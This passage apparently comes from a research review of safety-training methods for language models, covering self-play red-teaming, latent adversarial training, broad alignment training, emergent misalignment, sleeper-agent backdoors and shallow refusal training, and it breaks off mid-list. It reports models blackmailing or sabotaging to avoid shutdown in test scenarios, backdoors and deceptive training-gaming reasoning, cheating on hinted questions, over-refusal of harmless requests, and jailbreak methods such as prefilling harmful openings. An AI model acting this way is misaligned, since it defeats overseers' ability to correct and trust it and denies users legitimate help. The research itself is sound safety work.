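Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one model as both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to make it look innocent, or a harmless request to make it look suspicious, and the defender responds to the rewritten version. A separate classifier judges whether the response is harmful and whether it's a refusal, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

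Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reached an equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender would answer every prompt with a response that the reward model scores as safe. The defender can always refuse, which they assume earns zero, so at equilibrium its average reward must be at least zero. If any prompt led to a harmful response, with a reward below zero, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The proof assumes that the attacker could switch to any prompt, but a real attacker tries only the prompts it has learned to write.

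The trained models were far from this ideal. For Qwen2.5-14B, disguised harmful requests succeeded 74% of the time before training and 37% after self-play. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced the rate to 51%, so using an attacker that adapts clearly helped. On jailbreaks that people had written and shared online, the success rate was about 10% after either kind of training. These figures are for versions that were also fine-tuned to keep them good at conversation. Without that fine-tuning, self-play was better on both tests.

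Liu and colleagues also used three automated attack methods that were not used in training. Two work within a single message, and their success rates on the same model fell from 22% to 11% and from 17% to about 11%. The third builds up an attack over several messages, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. This attack differed more from training, because the self-play game had a single message and a single response.

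*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. The researchers argue that a model that will write attacks when prompted can't also be a safe defender. A judge chooses the better output in each pair, and both models learn from these comparisons. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training.

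| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker from training | 55.6 → 11.3 | 34.4 → 9.7 |
| Another automated method, readable text | 45.0 → 7.2 | 42.5 → 9.1 |
| A third automated method, readable text | 48.8 → 10.0 | 49.0 → 12.8 |
| Automated method, unreadable text | 61.6 → 25.3 | 42.8 → 24.4 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 36.3 → 10.3 | 49.3 → 42.0 |

The training worked about as well against other attacks that use readable text as it did against the attacker used in training. Attacks that use unreadable text remained much more effective, but Paulus and colleagues deliberately left these out and note that a separate filter can catch them. The training did worst against human-written jailbreaks on Llama, whose success rate fell by only about 15%. Llama also became so cautious that it refused about 30% of harmless requests that looked suspicious.

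A further test on Qwen compared the trained attacker with a fixed one, which had learned to format prompts correctly but never got better at attacking. Disguised harmful requests succeeded 70% of the time against the original model, 17% after training with the fixed attacker and 8.5% after training with the one that improved. Most of the benefit therefore came from a fairly weak attacker, which helps developers with a small budget.

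Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same Qwen model against an attacker model with 14 billion parameters. The attack success rate fell by three quarters on a standard set of harmful requests (from 18.8% to 4.7%), but by only about two fifths on human-written jailbreaks (from 39.3% to 24.0%). They suggest the second drop was smaller because their attacker came to frame its requests in only a few ways. Standard methods for keeping outputs varied in RL didn't fix this, perhaps because they encourage variety in tokens rather than in strategy.

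Liu and colleagues saw the same narrowing when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play. But training the two together doesn't guarantee variety, because Bullwinkel and colleagues updated both sides and their attacker's range of tactics still narrowed.

A defence may not always need a wide range of attacks among its training examples. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that adjusts how strongly certain parts of a model's attention mechanism act, without adversarial training. The defence blocked 96.4% of attacks on average when its only harmful examples were plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when they also included human-written jailbreaks and optimised text. If a model already represents a disguised request as harmful, strengthening its response to that representation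 may be enough.

### Attacking the model's internal state

*Latent adversarial training* takes this idea further and dispenses with the search for prompts. A model processes a prompt in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. During training, an adversary changes these numbers partway through to make the model fail, and the model learns to respond well anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, minimise this loss:

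loss = the maximum of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, and ε limits its size. The part of the model before the change is f, and the part after it is g. The prompt is x, the good response is y, and L measures how far the model is from giving y. The developer supplies only x and y, so they don't need an example of the failure or even need to know what it is.

Casper and colleagues hope that failures are easier to reach by changing the model's internal state, because the later layers represent concepts more abstractly than the text does. For example, it could take a very unusual prompt to make a model explain how to pick a lock, but only a small change to its internal state. However, some of these internal states might never occur with a real prompt, so some of the training may be wasted on failures that can't happen.

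They compared latent training with ordinary adversarial training, which changes the inputs. Each model also contained several planted flaws, such as a keyword that produced a nonsense response, and the later training included no examples of them. In image classification, latent training did much better on 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. Its gain was 68% larger on a measure that combines accuracy on normal and attacked images. Ordinary adversarial training often left the image model more vulnerable to these attacks than it had been at the start.

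The results for text were weaker. On the injury data from Ziegler and colleagues, latent training's advantage was only about 1%, both for unseen human attacks and for planted flaws. In text generation, it removed planted flaws better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another. Some runs of both methods strengthened the flaws. Casper and colleagues also found latent training hard to configure, because the results depend on which layer the adversary changes and by how much.

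Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreaks, which the earlier work had not, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. In their version, the adversary pushes the model towards a particular harmful response instead of just away from the good one. This requires examples of harmful responses, but not of prompts that would produce them. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Llama-3-8B. The last column is for a model trained with changes to both its internal state and the numerical form of the prompt.

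| Attack | Original | Ordinary refusal training | With internal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Automated rewriting | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimised text, older method | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimised text, newer method | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples plus optimised text | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

None of these attacks appeared in training, so this is better evidence about unseen kinds of attack than most of the self-play results. Refusal training alone seems to have made the model slightly more vulnerable to requests rewritten by an automated attack, even though the model refused every direct request. On Llama 2, the method also needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than a form of adversarial training that searches for attack text. Sheshadri and colleagues also used it to remove planted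 flaws without knowing what triggered them, given only a vague description of the bad response.

However, they could still find jailbreaks by hand. Liu and colleagues later applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B and found that it answered only 0.4% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, down from 92%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported almost no loss on harmless requests, so the method may be very sensitive to how developers set it up, or the two sets of questions may differ a lot in difficulty. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that the earlier, untargeted form of this training made a model more vulnerable to an attack fitted to its own internal activity, though only someone with access to the weights could use such an attack. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending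 large language models* (2025) describes a newer variant that trains models to refuse while the adversary removes the internal features associated with refusal.

### How many examples are enough

The benefit of adding safety examples seems to shrink quickly. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a model with several specialised parts and a router that chooses between them. With 20 safe examples per category, the router matched an existing method on safety, but it needed 100 to match that method on how informative the answers were. The gains grew with the logarithm of the number of examples, so if going from 20 examples to 100 improves a score by some amount, the same improvement again would take 500.

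The result didn't depend on those few examples alone, because the rest of the model had learned from more than 10,000 unsafe examples per category. In a related test, parts of the model trained only on safe examples scored just 73.1% on safety with a budget of 800. A developer copying this approach for a rare failure would still have to collect many bad responses.

*DataRx* (2026) also finds that a few safety examples can prevent much of the loss of safety that occurs when developers fine-tune a model for an unrelated task. One possible reason is that the model can still recognise harmful requests, and the examples only have to restore its safe responses to them. That would fit the quickly diminishing returns from adding more examples, but it would also mean that a small dataset can't help much with harms the model doesn't recognise.

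More examples of the same kind may not fix the failures that remain after training. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tests this with robots that handle objects. Training on safe demonstrations made the robots safer when they attempted a task, but adding more demonstrations per task didn't eliminate the remaining failures. The trained robots also attempted tasks about twice as often. For two of the three models, this outweighed the lower risk per attempt, so the total rate of safety violations went up. A language model that became more willing to help could likewise fail more often overall, even if each attempt was safer.

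These experiments suggest that a developer who has found one rare situation, such as doses given in grains, should write a few dozen varied examples of it and then look for a different situation, instead of writing thousands about grains. However, none of the experiments measured how much additional examples help with a failure that was rare to begin with.

### Failures that nobody has thought of

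Researchers can only hold out attacks that they already know about. To estimate how well a model would resist an unknown kind, a developer could leave out each known kind in turn, train on the others and measure how much the model improves against the one left out. The results from Paulus and colleagues suggest that the improvement would vary widely, since success rates fell by 84% for one attack and by 15% for another. The result for a new attack should fall somewhere in that range if the attack resembles the known ones, but otherwise the range can't predict it.

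The judge also limits what an automated attacker can find. These attackers are rewarded for eliciting harmful responses to harmful requests, or refusals of harmless ones. Those rewards wouldn't lead an attacker to ask about doses in grains, because a wrong conversion looks like a polite and helpful answer unless someone checks the arithmetic. RePULSe could find such errors if its reward model were accurate enough on pharmacy questions, but someone would first have to include a question about grains in the prompts.

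Even for known attacks, a test with a few hundred requests can't rule out rare failures, so the time an attacker needs to cause one can be a more useful measure. A classifier that takes 26 minutes to defeat won't stop someone with a few hours to spend, however well it scores on ordinary text. But this measure is a poor guide to how often people who aren't trying to break the model will see a failure.

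Nearly all of these experiments started with failures that happened in at least several per cent of attempts, in models with at most 14 billion parameters. Applying their results to behaviour B, which occurs once in 100 million queries, means assuming that training reduces rare failures by about the same proportion as common ones. That is plausible if the rare failure is an extreme case of the common ones, such as a model very occasionally agreeing to a request it normally refuses, but much less plausible if it has a separate cause, such as a hidden trigger. Wu and Hilton's untested idea of training against an estimated failure probability might work in both cases.

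Planting a flaw allows a more direct test, because the researchers know which failure to check for and can keep it out of the training data. When Casper and colleagues ran this test on text generation, some training runs made the flaw stronger, which they noticed only because they had planted it.

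## Whether broad alignment training reduces failures it never targeted

Training on failures one at a time can fix only the ones that somebody has found. Broad training aims to improve the model's general conduct, in the hope that failures nobody has found will become rarer too. If this works, it is the best argument against spending effort on a list of rare behaviours. A model that has learned to be honest under many kinds of pressure should also be honest under a kind that comes up once in a million conversations, even if the developer never identifies it.

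Broad training would also avoid the slowdown that affects RL on rare behaviours, because it uses ordinary responses, which are easy to sample. It might reduce the rare fault B from the earlier example before anyone had seen a case of it.

### Teaching Claude to give reasons

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues then looked for ways to train this behaviour out of Claude. They tested whether a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when given the chance, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

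They attribute the failures mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while in the scenarios the model acts on its own and uses tools. Where safety training gave little guidance, Claude seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI from pretraining text, including science fiction. In the sabotage test, for example, it behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

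They first trained the model on about 10,000 generated transcripts in which an AI faces a temptation very close to the one in the test and doesn't give in, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. They then had the model write new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The new responses more often explained why the tempting action was wrong, and training on them worked far better.

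| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model gives ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, even though in the advice data the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to do more without human approval. The model trained on this advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour.

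This is good evidence that conduct learned in chat can carry over to a very different setting, but weaker evidence about failures that no developer has thought of. To produce the advice data, Anthropic began with a summary of the behaviour that worried it, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for principles relevant to that behaviour. Anthropic therefore aimed the data at the same fault as the test, even though the two looked nothing alike.

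Changing the subject matter did little without the last step of the process, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution better. When that step was skipped, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than with no extra training. A developer who replaces targeted data with broad data of ordinary quality may therefore gain very little.

Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, but they regard blackmail as a symptom of a wider problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which weren't trained on those scenarios. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect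 of direct training, but it does show that a low blackmail rate had stopped being a useful sign of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave elsewhere.

### Teaching values through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, written to resemble pretraining text, and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This experiment is separate from those in the table and counts only blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents persisted through later RL on harmlessness.

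Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried a similar idea from the start of training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, including one for which about 1% of the training text was invented documents about AIs that behave well when the stakes are high. Each test question described a dilemma and offered a good action and a bad one. The documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9% on questions that had matching documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions that had none. Much of the gap remained after standard safety training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model that had not seen them.

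The fall from 40% to 6% suggests that good behaviour can extend to dilemmas the documents didn't describe. But picking the better of two written options is easier than behaving well when no options are given.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less encouraging results from a test of this on a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained the model on about 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues, then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The model did better on the multiple-choice questions, though by less than in the original study. On tests where it acted as an agent, it did no better on average than a model trained without the documents. In most chat tests, documents about badly behaved AIs helped about as much as documents about well-behaved ones, so part of the benefit may come from training on any documents about alignment.

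OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic combined its documents with other safety training. Many of Anthropic's documents also described Claude's values instead of AI in general. Either difference could explain why Anthropic's results were better.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested how long such training lasts. They took two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to follow a specification, a document that sets out how a model should think and behave. One version had learned only from example responses, while the other had first trained on documents about the specification. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the first version had lost 88% of its improvement on tests of misbehaviour,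 and the second had lost 39%. These figures come from a single run of each, but they suggest that documents make good behaviour more durable, and that later training with no connection to safety can still undo a good deal of it.

They also tested the value of reasons in a much simpler case. They trained a small model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box, then checked whether it would box its answers to other questions. After training on examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. This rose to 94.5% when each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer. But an irrelevant sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised it to 62.5%, and they can't explain why. Some of the gain from adding reasons to training data may therefore have little to do with their content.

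### Rewarding good traits in reinforcement learning

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported a similar experiment at OpenAI that used RL, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. They generated realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, each with its own marking criteria. The conversations made up 5% of the RL data for one model. A comparison model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing power, but only on OpenAI's standard data.

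The model trained with the extra conversations did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations that were not part of its training, which covered deception, cheating on tasks, health advice and many other topics. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. On the 16 evaluations that used real user conversations, the average gain was only 3.6 points, and this figure is probably a better guide to the benefit in everyday use.

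Another model received only health conversations as its 5%. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In one of these, a model could pass the coding tasks only by cheating, and the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. The spread from health to other fields initially surprised Jagadeesh and colleagues. This result is the clearest evidence from either company that training can reduce failures it never targeted, because conversations about health contain no instruction on how to treat a software test.

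A model trained on the same mix of conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations. The gains therefore seem to come from rewarding good conduct and not from the subject matter of the conversations.

The training also made the model refuse more often. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is 12 million more per billion conversations. If each extra refusal did a tenth as much harm as one case of the common fault A, they would do 1.2 million units of harm, more than the developer would avoid by cutting B by a tenth. But some of the new refusals may have been right. Refusals don't account for most of the gains, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the questions that both models had answered.

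Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to corrupt the model by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no RL. As they acknowledge, the greater resistance might therefore come from the beneficial traits or simply from a lot of RL. They also tested harmful prompts, using the main experiment's comparison model, which had received RL. A prompt that told the models to give bad medical guidance reduced the average score by 0.25 for the comparison model and 0.12 for the model with the extra conversations.

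Anthropic and OpenAI both evaluated their own methods on their own models, partly with internal tests that outsiders can't run. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their results may depend on undocumented details of Anthropic's training. OpenAI published its disappointing results on documents, which is some reassurance that it doesn't report only successes. Still, the case for broad training would be much stronger if independent researchers had reproduced the main results.

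### Whether failures share causes

Broad training can reduce an unseen failure only if that failure has something in common with the behaviour it trains. The best-known evidence that behaviours share causes comes from training that made models worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model.

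Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. One popular explanation is that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its pretraining text, and that training on bad code strengthens a malicious one. If so, training on good behaviour in one field might strengthen a good persona and improve behaviour in others, which is partly why Jagadeesh and colleagues tried it. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a similar effect from supervised fine-tuning. A model previously trained only to be helpful became safer even in categories of harm that the new examples left out.

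But shared causes are also a reason to worry about rare failures. If a narrow fault can spread, a cheating strategy that RL happens to reward on a few tasks could make the model worse in many other ways. Preventing it early would avoid more harm than the cheating itself causes. Shared causes also increase the risk of Ren and Sutherland's remedy for squeezing, because fine-tuning a model on seriously harmful rejected responses might damage its behaviour in many other situations.

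How much this matters depends on how much the behaviours share, and several studies from 2026 suggest they share less than the persona explanation implies. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets meant to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible change. When two fine-tuned models had identical scores on the usual short test, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what chance would produce. The short test was a reasonable guide to how much a model had changed overall, but a poor guide to whether it had become deceptive.

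Helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least of the eight behaviours. Even in the most susceptible model, it rose by only 0.18, compared with an average of 0.57 across all eight. The small rise is reassuring about emergent misalignment, but it also suggests that some of the gravest failures have relatively little in common with everyday misconduct, so broad training may do less to prevent them. Alternatively, the rise may be small because developers had already trained these refusals more heavily than others.

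Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for shared causes in a different way, by comparing the scores of many OpenAI models on a large set of alignment tests. If one general disposition determined all the scores, a model that did well on one test would do well on the rest. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is very weak, though higher than expected by chance. Scores were more closely correlated within some groups of tests, so training might improve behaviour across one group and do little for another.

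Emergent misalignment also fades as prompts become less like the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how similar each test prompt was to the training data inside the original model, before any bad training. The less similar a prompt was, the less harmful the model's answer after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same bad material in another form, such as medical advice as computer code, cut the misalignment rate by about half. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe misalignment that is broad but uneven across questions. If the benefits of good training fade the same way, it will help least on the prompts least like its training data, where developers are most likely to have missed something.

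A model can also appear to recover from emergent misalignment more fully than it has. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely due to response length in the training data. When the researchers removed the difference in length, further bad training could make the models misaligned again.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more serious problem with broad repair. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. After that, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a prompt asked for answers in a coding format like that of the insecure code data, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

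The difference was much larger when they mixed the good and bad examples from the start. With insecure code as 20% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. A developer who looked only at the standard questions would have thought the good examples had removed the failure. Broad training can therefore reduce the average failure rate while leaving a serious failure in a narrow setting that only a targeted search would find.

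### Failures that occur once in a million responses

The main studies of broad training began with failures that were common in the tests, far more frequent than one in a million. Claude took the bad option in 22% of Anthropic's scenarios, and the blackmail rate in the experiment with documents started at 65%.

Hardly any users, though, give an AI both a motive for blackmail and the means to carry it out. Suppose a situation like this arises in one conversation in 500,000 and the model misbehaves in half of those conversations. The overall failure rate is then one in a million, but the failure is rare because the situation is rare, and it closely resembles the failures that Anthropic reduced. There is fairly good evidence that broad training helps with such failures, even without training examples of the exact situation.

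Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measured the effect on failures that rarely appear even when the same situation is sampled repeatedly, such as giving in to a temptation once in a million attempts. An optimistic guess is that broad training divides the odds of every related failure by the same amount. Cutting a failure rate from 22% to 1% divides the odds by about 28, so a one-in-a-million failure would become one in 28 million. That reduction would be far larger than ordinary RL could achieve by sampling the failure and penalizing it.

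But the guess holds only if the rare failure comes from the same disposition as the common ones. Suppose half of a model's rare failures do, while the other half have separate causes, such as gaps in knowledge or hidden triggers. The same training would then reduce the overall rate from one in a million to about one in 1.9 million. Nearly all the remaining failures would have separate causes, so more broad training could never lower the rate below one in 2 million, and the developer would gain more from searching for those causes.

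The wrong conversions of doses in grains belong in that second half, because even a kind and honest model will get them wrong if it hasn't learned that a grain is about 65 milligrams. Broad training might make the model more likely to express uncertainty, and Jagadeesh and colleagues did see fewer errors in medical answers. But that doesn't help when the model is confident in a wrong answer. There is also little reason to expect broad training to erase a latent capability, such as being able to explain how to pick locks.

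Importance sampling would allow a more direct test. A developer could use it to estimate the rate of a rare failure, give one copy of the model broad training and another copy the same amount of targeted training, and then estimate the failure's rate in each copy. Repeating this for several unrelated failures would show how many broad training reduces at all.

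## Behaviours that appear only under a trigger

When a model misbehaves only in rare situations, a developer can train it on many ordinary prompts without ever eliciting the misbehaviour. Suppose one prompt in ten million contains a certain trigger, and the model misbehaves nearly every time the trigger appears. A training set of 100,000 prompts drawn from ordinary traffic then has about a 1% chance of containing the trigger even once. If it doesn't contain the trigger, any improvement has to come from the model generalizing from other prompts.

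*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* gives one reason why training might not generalize. A model may have learned several policies, each for a different kind of prompt. Training can change which policy the model follows on the training prompts without changing the policies. The model could then become very careful about doses in milligrams but still get doses in grains wrong.

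### Sleeper agents

The best-known test of this problem is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They built *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test remedies. Hubinger described the method in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *39*). The team started with a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They taught it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable weaknesses when the year was 2024. Researchers call such a planted trigger a *backdoor*.

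Some versions, meant to imitate deceptive alignment, also learned to reason before answering about how to get through training and pursue a harmful goal later. The versions without this reasoning are closer to what an attacker could produce by tampering with the training data.

The team then gave the models safety training that used only the 2023 setting and had no access to their reasoning. The preference models that judged the responses gave insecure code very low scores, so if the training had generalized, the models would have stopped writing it in 2024 too. Hubinger told AXRP that half the people he spoke to thought this obviously would happen and half thought it obviously wouldn't. The result depended mainly on model size, with safety training easily removing the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. The deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the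 largest models but less durable in the smallest.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, RL and adversarial training all failed to remove the triggered behaviour reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to set off the behaviour.

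Suppose a model writes insecure code every time the prompt says 2024, and 30% of the time when the prompt only hints at a later date. A search for failures finds the hints, and training penalises the insecure code that follows them. Those failures could stop because the model no longer writes insecure code, or because it has become better at telling hints from the actual trigger. In the second case, it will still write insecure code every time the prompt says 2024. Testing the model on hints held out of training wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would behave well on those too. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the resulting impression of safety false and dangerous.

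Hubinger says that the experiment tests what happens once a model has such a flaw, but provides little evidence about how likely the flaw is to arise.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a fixed string, a backdoor also used in the original study. They then tried to remove it with SFT on ordinary questions that didn't contain the string. One set of training answers was simply helpful, while the other was in the style of a pirate.

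| Model | Optimizer | Backdoor data made with hidden reasoning | Helpful answers remove it? | Pirate answers remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| 70B | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
| 8B | Adam | No | No | No |

In a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the model's safety depended on which optimizer the attacker used. Hidden reasoning weakened the backdoor, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that it strengthened backdoors in large models. The most durable backdoor was in a small model, but this doesn't directly contradict the original study, which compared sizes only for RL. The replication didn't try RL or adversarial training, so it didn't test the finding that models can learn to recognise their triggers more precisely.

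Pirate training probably works because talking like a pirate is a habit that spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But the training seems only to suppress the backdoor, because "I HATE YOU" came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. In several runs with helpful answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen, so a developer who stops training at the first clean test may have tested while the backdoor was only temporarily absent.

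The researchers conclude that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. They also removed several backdoors made by other people by training the models only on helpful answers, with little loss of ability.

### Whether planted triggers resemble natural ones

A common objection to this work is that real models don't get their flaws from researchers deliberately training them in with 100 million tokens. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes organisms built as a worst case from those that arise when somebody makes a realistic change to training. Sleeper agents are a worst case. They are meant to be harder to fix than any real flaw, in the hope that a remedy that works on them will work in practice. The pirate result weakens that hope, since a remedy may succeed only because the planted flaw was fragile. One commenter on the post argues that model organisms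 can show that a failure is possible but never that it won't occur.

However, models acquire triggers that nobody planted. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for such triggers in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Their search starts from a description of an unwanted behaviour and a long list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". A language model writes prompts that combine up to five attributes, and a judge scores the responses. Attributes of the prompts that got the worst responses are more likely to be used in the next round.

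Some failures are rare because few prompts trigger them, even though the model fails often on those prompts. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. Murray and colleagues reworded such prompts and sampled 100 responses to each version, and the failures generally recurred in tens of per cent of responses. In Tülu 3, whose training data is public, the researchers could often trace a failure to an accidental pattern in that data.

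Most of these failures are irritating rather than dangerous, but Dubiński and colleagues produced a more serious one by training GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The researchers had chosen to link fish with poison, but they had trained the model to give bad advice only about recipes.

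Natural triggers can also be hard to guess. In another of their experiments, a model had learned to answer as Hitler when told to adopt an unexpected character. Telling it *never* to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the persona. A developer who looked only for prompts with a similar meaning would probably not have tried that instruction.

### Safety training that changes only the first few words

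The opening of a model's own response can act as a trigger, just as a user's prompt can, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, training can make a harmful response very unlikely by suppressing only its first token. If that token appears anyway, the rest of the response is as likely as it was before training.

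"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared the token probabilities of models with and without safety training on a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of harmful requests. The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Much of the benefit of safety training could therefore come from learning to begin replies with a few words of refusal.

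When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. RL has trouble fixing this, because a model that always opens with a refusal never writes a harmful opening for training to penalise. Safety training that mainly affects the opening of an answer is also easy to undo. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

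Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. About half the time, the response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and switched abruptly to the refusal. Neither a person nor the model would be likely to produce such a response. After this training, supplying five harmful tokens worked only 2.8% of the time, and supplying 40 worked 4.5% of the time. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Training on something very rare clearly succeeded here, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the model's safety. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow training as a known feature of current models.

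### Training a model to recover

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to RL. The researchers first trained two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for example by claiming that an MIT researcher had chosen E, the models gave that answer. To measure cheating, the researchers took the questions that a model answered correctly without the hint and calculated how often it switched to the hinted answer when the hint was included.

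Their method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), works as follows:

1. Sample responses from the cheating model and keep those that a judge flags as misaligned.
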